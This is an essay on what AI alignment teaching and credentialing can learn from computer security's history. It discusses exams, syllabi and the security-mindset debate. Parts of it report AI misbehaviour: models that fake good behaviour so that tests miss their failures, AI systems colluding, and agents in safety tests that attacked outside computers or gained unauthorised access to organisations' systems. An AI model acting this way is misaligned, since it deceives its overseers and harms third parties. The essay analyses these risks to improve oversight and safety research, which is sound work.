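| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong training | Debate | Representation engineering |
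|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude with one another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
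| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share almost all of their weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than one might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries are their reasoned judgments, not measured failure rates.

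A shared framing could cause this kind of overlap. If most researchers learned that alignment means giving a model the right feedback, they would probably invent many techniques that depend on good feedback and few that still work when people can't tell good answers from bad ones. However, Dung and Mai did not study how researchers learn, and they explain much of the overlap they found more simply, by noting that the three cheap techniques all build on the same standard way of training language models. Researchers with very different educations might produce techniques with the same weaknesses if companies would only adopt ones that fit that process.

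## What can alignment take from security's experience, and where does the comparison fail?

Security practitioners discovered many of their mistakes when someone broke in. When a company followed bad advice and lost its customers' records, investigators could sometimes trace the loss to the advice, and teachers had a new example for their courses. Alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because the failures they fear most may be rare, slow to appear, or hidden.

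### How soon would anyone notice a bad lesson?

Suppose security courses teach a mistaken rule, and each year one in 100 companies that follow it suffers a serious breach as a result. If 10,000 companies follow the rule, investigators have about 100 breaches a year to learn from. Now suppose alignment courses teach a mistaken technique, one in 100 advanced AI models trained with it causes a disaster, and companies release 20 such models a year. The chance of three years without a disaster is 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent. If the field kept doubling every 20 months, it would more than triple in those three years, so most of its members would have joined while the courses were teaching the mistake.

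Failures may be harder to learn from in alignment than in security, because a model can hide them. A model that fakes good behaviour gets the same test results as one that behaves well, so a useless technique could look like a success. Spies also try to leave no trace, but many other attackers reveal themselves because they want a ransom or a reputation.

*Security Mindset*, by a security practitioner writing as elspood, describes a client that failed the same security test every year. An attacker could type program code into the client's web forms, and the website would pass it to other visitors' browsers, which ran it. Each year the client blocked the particular code elspood had used, and the next year a slightly different version got through. The real solution was to convert special characters so that browsers would display the code as text. Software developers needed many such failures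 to understand this. But elspood expected that alignment researchers would probably not see several real examples of each kind of failure and would have to imagine them instead.

That 2022 prediction now looks too pessimistic about minor failures. In 2026 Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the third alarm in three weeks about AI agents that seemed to go on hacking sprees (*Control. Ownership. Perspective*). All three began with safety tests, run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. Researchers can compare such cases for common causes. But a model that attacks outside computers during a badly contained test may have little in common with one that hides its aims until nobody can stop it, so researchers may not learn much about the worst failures from the minor ones.

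### Who does the work, and who controls access to it?

Security has hundreds of thousands of practitioners, and much of their work follows established procedures. AI safety has far fewer people, many of them researchers. An exam can check whether an administrator knows how to configure a firewall because the examiner knows the right answer, but nobody knows the right answers to many questions in alignment research. Security's experience with credentials is therefore most relevant to whatever parts of alignment work become routine.

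A small field can revise its courses faster than ISC2 revises its exams. If ISC2 had started a revision in June 2024, when BlueDot added its session on control, it would have finished in December 2025 at the earliest, ten months after the last round of BlueDot's short alignment course began. Security's slow revision process would be a poor model for a subject that changes this quickly.

But security's outsiders had much better access to what they criticised. Members of the L0pht could get a copy of Windows NT and attack it without asking Microsoft. Anyone who wants to examine a leading AI company's unreleased model needs the company's permission. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute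 was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test it. The institute has £360 million of public money, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, and security experts widely cited its findings, but it still needed Anthropic's consent. Outsiders can freely study published models, but those may not have the same faults as unreleased ones.

AI companies also employ many alignment researchers and pay for some research elsewhere. In this respect alignment is more like security in the 1970s than in the 1990s. In the 1970s, the military's worry about secrets shaped most security research. An AI company could similarly shape alignment research just by paying for work on the problems it has noticed, without telling anyone what to conclude.

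### Does the security mindset transfer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for teaching alignment researchers to think like security professionals. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, starts with a program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input and so has 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, the chance that a random input is one of these is about 1 in 10^2300. Trying a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may.

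The danger in this example comes more from the search for flaws than from the attacker's malice. Yudkowsky argues that anything that selects strongly for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. An AI searching for ways to achieve its goal could do this without malice.

The dialogue distinguishes this mindset from "ordinary paranoia". A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief who wants the password file, and so encrypts the file and hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset doubts that any hiding place will work, and designs the system to store only hashes, so that a thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords. This removes the need to assume that the file will stay hidden. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight. Developers should make it stop after a fixed amount of improvement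 and wait for a person to check, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it will improve. This safeguard works at any speed, as long as the stopping mechanism works.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training an AI to have good values is unlike security because nobody is trying to defeat the training. If a defence blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will find the other 1 per cent and use those, so the defence soon blocks almost nothing. Training has no attacker searching for its failures, so a method that produces good values 99 per cent of the time should work equally well the next time.

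Pope also warns that many rules security people take for granted don't hold in machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, or add together the changes from separate rounds of training to get a model good at several tasks. Rearranging the steps of an encryption program would usually ruin it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary too, but thinks developers should aim to avoid creating one.

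One reply is that developers choose the data and rewards before they know what sort of model they will get. If most choices lead to a hostile model, developers need to be suspicious of their own plans from the start. The disagreement about the security mindset therefore depends largely on how likely ordinary training is to go wrong. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent in 2023, while Yudkowsky considered it nearly certain.

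Developers could still need to be cautious even with a reliable training method. If a method works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 models is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If a single bad model could cause a catastrophe, developers would also need ways to find and restrain it. AI systems have already attacked real computers, so people who test and monitor finished models need security habits, whether or not those habits help with training.

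elspood has some practical advice on teaching these habits. Software teams often describe a new feature in a "user story", a short account of what a user wants to do. elspood asked them to add three "abuser stories" about ways to misuse it. Most engineers found this way of thinking hard to learn, but one or two "champions" on a team improved the results greatly. The best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation's software had, in elspood's experience, was how much its leaders supported security. This is one person's experience, without published figures. If it is right, though, even an excellent course would do little for researchers whose managers reward them only for speed.

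Security's history would be useful even if Pope were right about training, because part of it is about how funders, examiners and teachers kept a framing in place. How they did that has little to do with whether neural networks resemble ordinary software.

### What did security's standards teach about testing AI?

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, considered this question in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft. Since the 1960s, many experts have believed that the way to secure computers is to write standards and test systems against them. Baker calls the result "at best a partial success", although nobody has found a better answer. He thinks the reasons this approach fell short may indicate how AI standards will succeed and fail.

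Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises this paper and seven others, on fields including aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The experts agreed that early decisions about testing are hard to undo, and Baker observed that they often carry the "DNA" of the moment they were made. The Orange Book, with its secrecy labels for shared military mainframes, is a good example.

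Aviation and medicine rely on strict tests before a product goes on sale, which give strong assurance but are slow to adapt. In security, and in regulators' stress tests of banks, testing may serve more to reveal risks than to trigger enforcement. Readers should allow for Microsoft's interest in flexible rules as an AI developer. Even so, the Orange Book's history supports Baker's point about early decisions.

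Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, views security's record more favourably. Her *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* argues that security "found its footing" by turning good practice into adaptable standards, and that a failure to govern AI now could lock in badly designed systems. Ciaran Martin sees a similar opportunity. He says on Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that people built the internet without security in mind but can set standards for newer technologies from the start. But he thinks standards and tests take an organisation only 80 or 90 per cent of the way, after which people must use their judgment. Even in security, he says, measurements of what works are "very, very hard to come by".

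These views are easier to reconcile if standards cover only what people know how to do. Evaluators could agree now on how to keep a dangerous test away from the public internet. They have much less reason to agree on one definition of alignment and grade every model against it.

### What do the first AI certificates cover?

Companies and professional bodies already sell several AI certificates. The table gives examples from the IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*, IT Brief New Zealand's *CompTIA launches SecAI+ to tackle AI security skills* (2026), OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* (2026), and an announcement by GIAC, a certification body that works with SANS. The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, and ISACA is one for people who audit and manage computer systems.

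| Certificate | Provider | Subject | Exam or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Professional (AIGP) | IAPP | Guiding an organisation's use of AI so that it is safe and trustworthy | 100 questions in three hours |
| Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) | ISACA | AI governance, risk management, and technical controls | An existing security certification, an exam, an ethics code and continuing education |
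| SecAI+ | CompTIA | Protecting AI systems, and using AI in security work | Aimed at people who deal with AI security risks |
| OSAI | OffSec | Attacking AI systems with permission | A 24-hour practical challenge |
| Four role-based certificates | SANS and GIAC | Attack, generative AI, automation and detection | Practical exercises matched to job tasks |

Most of these certificates deal with protecting AI systems from attackers or managing their use inside an organisation, and none is in alignment research. A manager hiring someone to check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended would learn little from seeing one on a job application.

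Candidates for the AAISM must already hold either the CISSP or the CISM, ISACA's own management certification. Those who take the CISSP route to this AI security qualification must therefore first study part of the old security canon, Bell and LaPadula's rules for military secrets. This may do no harm, and it ensures that candidates know some security. It also shows how a new credential can give people another reason to keep an old one.

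The AIGP has changed faster than the CISSP. When the IAPP published the first version of the AIGP body of knowledge, it expected to review it every six months. In February 2025 it cut the domains from seven to four and merged overlapping material. Rearranging topics doesn't necessarily change how the subject is understood, but the revision shows that a certifying body can update its list within a few years.

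ISC2 also plans a certificate. In July 2026 it was looking for volunteers to define the body of knowledge and write questions, and it hoped to begin trials in early 2027, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026). An ISC2 representative said that members wanted a certificate and industry was interested. This demand may be a good reason to sell one, but it doesn't show that a lack of certified people is causing harm. Employers have warned job seekers about certification "alphabet soup".

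### Which alignment work is ready for credentials?

Auditing, misuse testing and research may differ in whether they meet the National Academies' two criteria, which are a stable occupation and a deficiency that credentials would fix.

Auditors evaluate AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Some of what they need to know is stable, such as how to design a fair test, how to tell a real difference from chance, and how to keep a model away from real targets. The tests themselves change much faster. Schneier's blog post *On AI Security* recommends a report which argues that benchmarks don't really measure AI capabilities, and that a good score does not make a system secure. The report also says that software security took 30 years to progress from attacks on finished programs, through analysis of their code, to standards for how developers work.

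There is credible evidence that auditing is deficient. PostQuantum, a security website, describes misconfigured tests in which three Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside evaluator, detected the problem. The website compares this to security assessments of businesses that handle card payments. Several businesses passed their assessments and then suffered major breaches, so the industry's standards council set stricter qualifications for assessors and stricter checks on their work.

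It is less clear that a certificate would have prevented the AI incidents. Ciaran Martin considers the AI Security Institute the world's foremost independent evaluator in this area, and one of its tests went wrong too, so a shortage of able staff isn't an obvious explanation. If nobody checked a test network's settings, requiring a second person to approve them would probably help more than an exam.

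The National Academies also list doubts about accountability as a possible deficiency. An evaluator who depends on a company for fees or access has a reason to soften a critical report, and a professional body could expel anyone who did. But it would first have to discover that the report had been softened, and expulsion would not give the remaining evaluators better access. Auditing as a whole is therefore not ready to professionalize. A narrow certificate in running dangerous tests safely, similar to certification in digital forensics, might be feasible once evaluators agree on the procedures.

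Testing AI systems for misuse, often called red teaming, is closer to an existing security job. In *On Generative AI Security*, Schneier (2025) lists eight lessons from a Microsoft team that tested 100 AI products. Testers should learn what a system can do and where people use it, but they don't need to calculate how a model's internal numbers affect its answers, because simpler attacks work. Automation lets them test more, but human testers remain crucial. These lessons are general enough that they could stay useful for years, and much of the knowledge needed to attack ordinary software also applies to AI systems.

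However, a tester can't say that a model has misbehaved without knowing how it should behave. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, the first "Hackers' Almanack" from the DEF CON convention argued that the public can't properly test AI models because documentation of what the models should do is fragmented. An examiner can avoid this problem by setting clear rules for a practice system, but candidates who pass will then work on products without clear rules.

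Customers who know little about AI probably do struggle to choose a good tester, although much of the evidence for this comes from organisations that sell certificates. Of the three kinds of work, testing is the most ready for credentials, as long as they are voluntary, practical and valid for only a year or two. They should also be narrow in scope, because someone who can trick a customer service chatbot into revealing private records may not know whether its answer to a biology question would help a terrorist.

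Open-ended alignment research meets neither criterion. Researchers disagree about what alignment is, so they could hardly agree on what every researcher should know. No one has shown that the field has a deficiency that certifying researchers would fix. The National Academies also warned that rigid screening can exclude creative people when a field needs "sideways" thinking. For example, if examiners in 2022 had asked candidates to sort failures into outer and inner alignment, they might have marked Alex Turner down for rejecting that division.

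### How could alignment keep its canon easy to revise?

The simplest precaution is to put a review date on every syllabus and drop any reading that nobody has reapproved by then. The IAPP's six-monthly reviews are a precedent, but ISC2 fell behind its own schedule, which suggests that courses need automatic removal as well as a date. If two reviewers each spent an hour on every reading, a course with 30 readings would need 60 hours of work per review. Teachers would also have to rewrite exercises, and people who took the course in different years would share fewer readings.

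Teachers could also assign the best objection alongside each framing. Turner's essay would fit beside the MIT students' readings on inner alignment, and a class on the security mindset could read Yudkowsky and Pope together. Five 20-minute objections would take up less than 6 per cent of BlueDot's 30-hour course. Psychology textbooks had room for criticism of Milgram but left it out, so it may be safer to let critics choose the reading that represents them. Some beginners will side with the better writer because they don't yet know enough to judge the arguments, but they will know that there is a dispute.

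Rival courses offer more protection, because a mistake in one doesn't reach everybody. A small group can write a course, as CORE's founders did in economics, but an alignment course also needs students, discussion leaders and usually a donor. Two courses that rely on the same donor may be less independent than they look. Graduates of rival courses may also use the same word for different things, as researchers already do with "alignment".

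Readings from outside the field can reveal problems that its members have missed, as economics did for security. Alignment students could read Ross Anderson on incentives, or research on how AI systems discriminate. Such readings take longer to understand because they were written for other readers, and teachers may choose badly in a subject they don't know. Pope's warning also applies, since an idea that works in economics or security may depend on something that isn't true of neural networks.

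Finally, the field could limit certificates to narrow roles, as the National Academies' example of digital forensics suggests. Employers and fellowships would then still rely on publications, references and personal contacts to judge researchers, which favours people who already know someone in the field. A well-designed exam might be fairer to talented people without contacts, so fellowships that don't use one should offer them another way in, such as a paid trial project.

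### Could alignment have too little canon?

Some critics think alignment has the opposite problem. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wanted to answer the claim that their work on AI will destroy the world, but in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) they complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that unites the AI safety community. They settled on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the nearest thing to a canonical case. Many alignment researchers don't share the book's pessimism, so an answer to it doesn't address the views of much of the field.

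A weak canon can also waste newcomers' time. If each of the roughly 2,000 researchers due to go through fellowships in 2026 spent one month on something others had already tried, the field would lose about 167 years of work. Established researchers would have to spend time explaining the same problems to each new group. Kuhn's case for a shared framing supports this worry.

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment work repeats earlier work. Fellowships could find out by asking mentors to record how often a proposed project has already been done. Some repetition is valuable, though, as psychology's failed replications showed.

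Much of this waste comes from not knowing what others have tried, and researchers can share that knowledge without sharing a framing. Everyone in the field could know about the boat that circled for points, the player that ran past its coin, and the main objections to the usual explanations of both. They should also know about failed projects. If someone like Wentworth's Alice gives up on a hard problem without writing down what she tried, the next person to choose it may lose months repeating her work. A public list of the field's main arguments, with the best reply to each, would also give critics such as Barnett and colleagues specific claims to answer.
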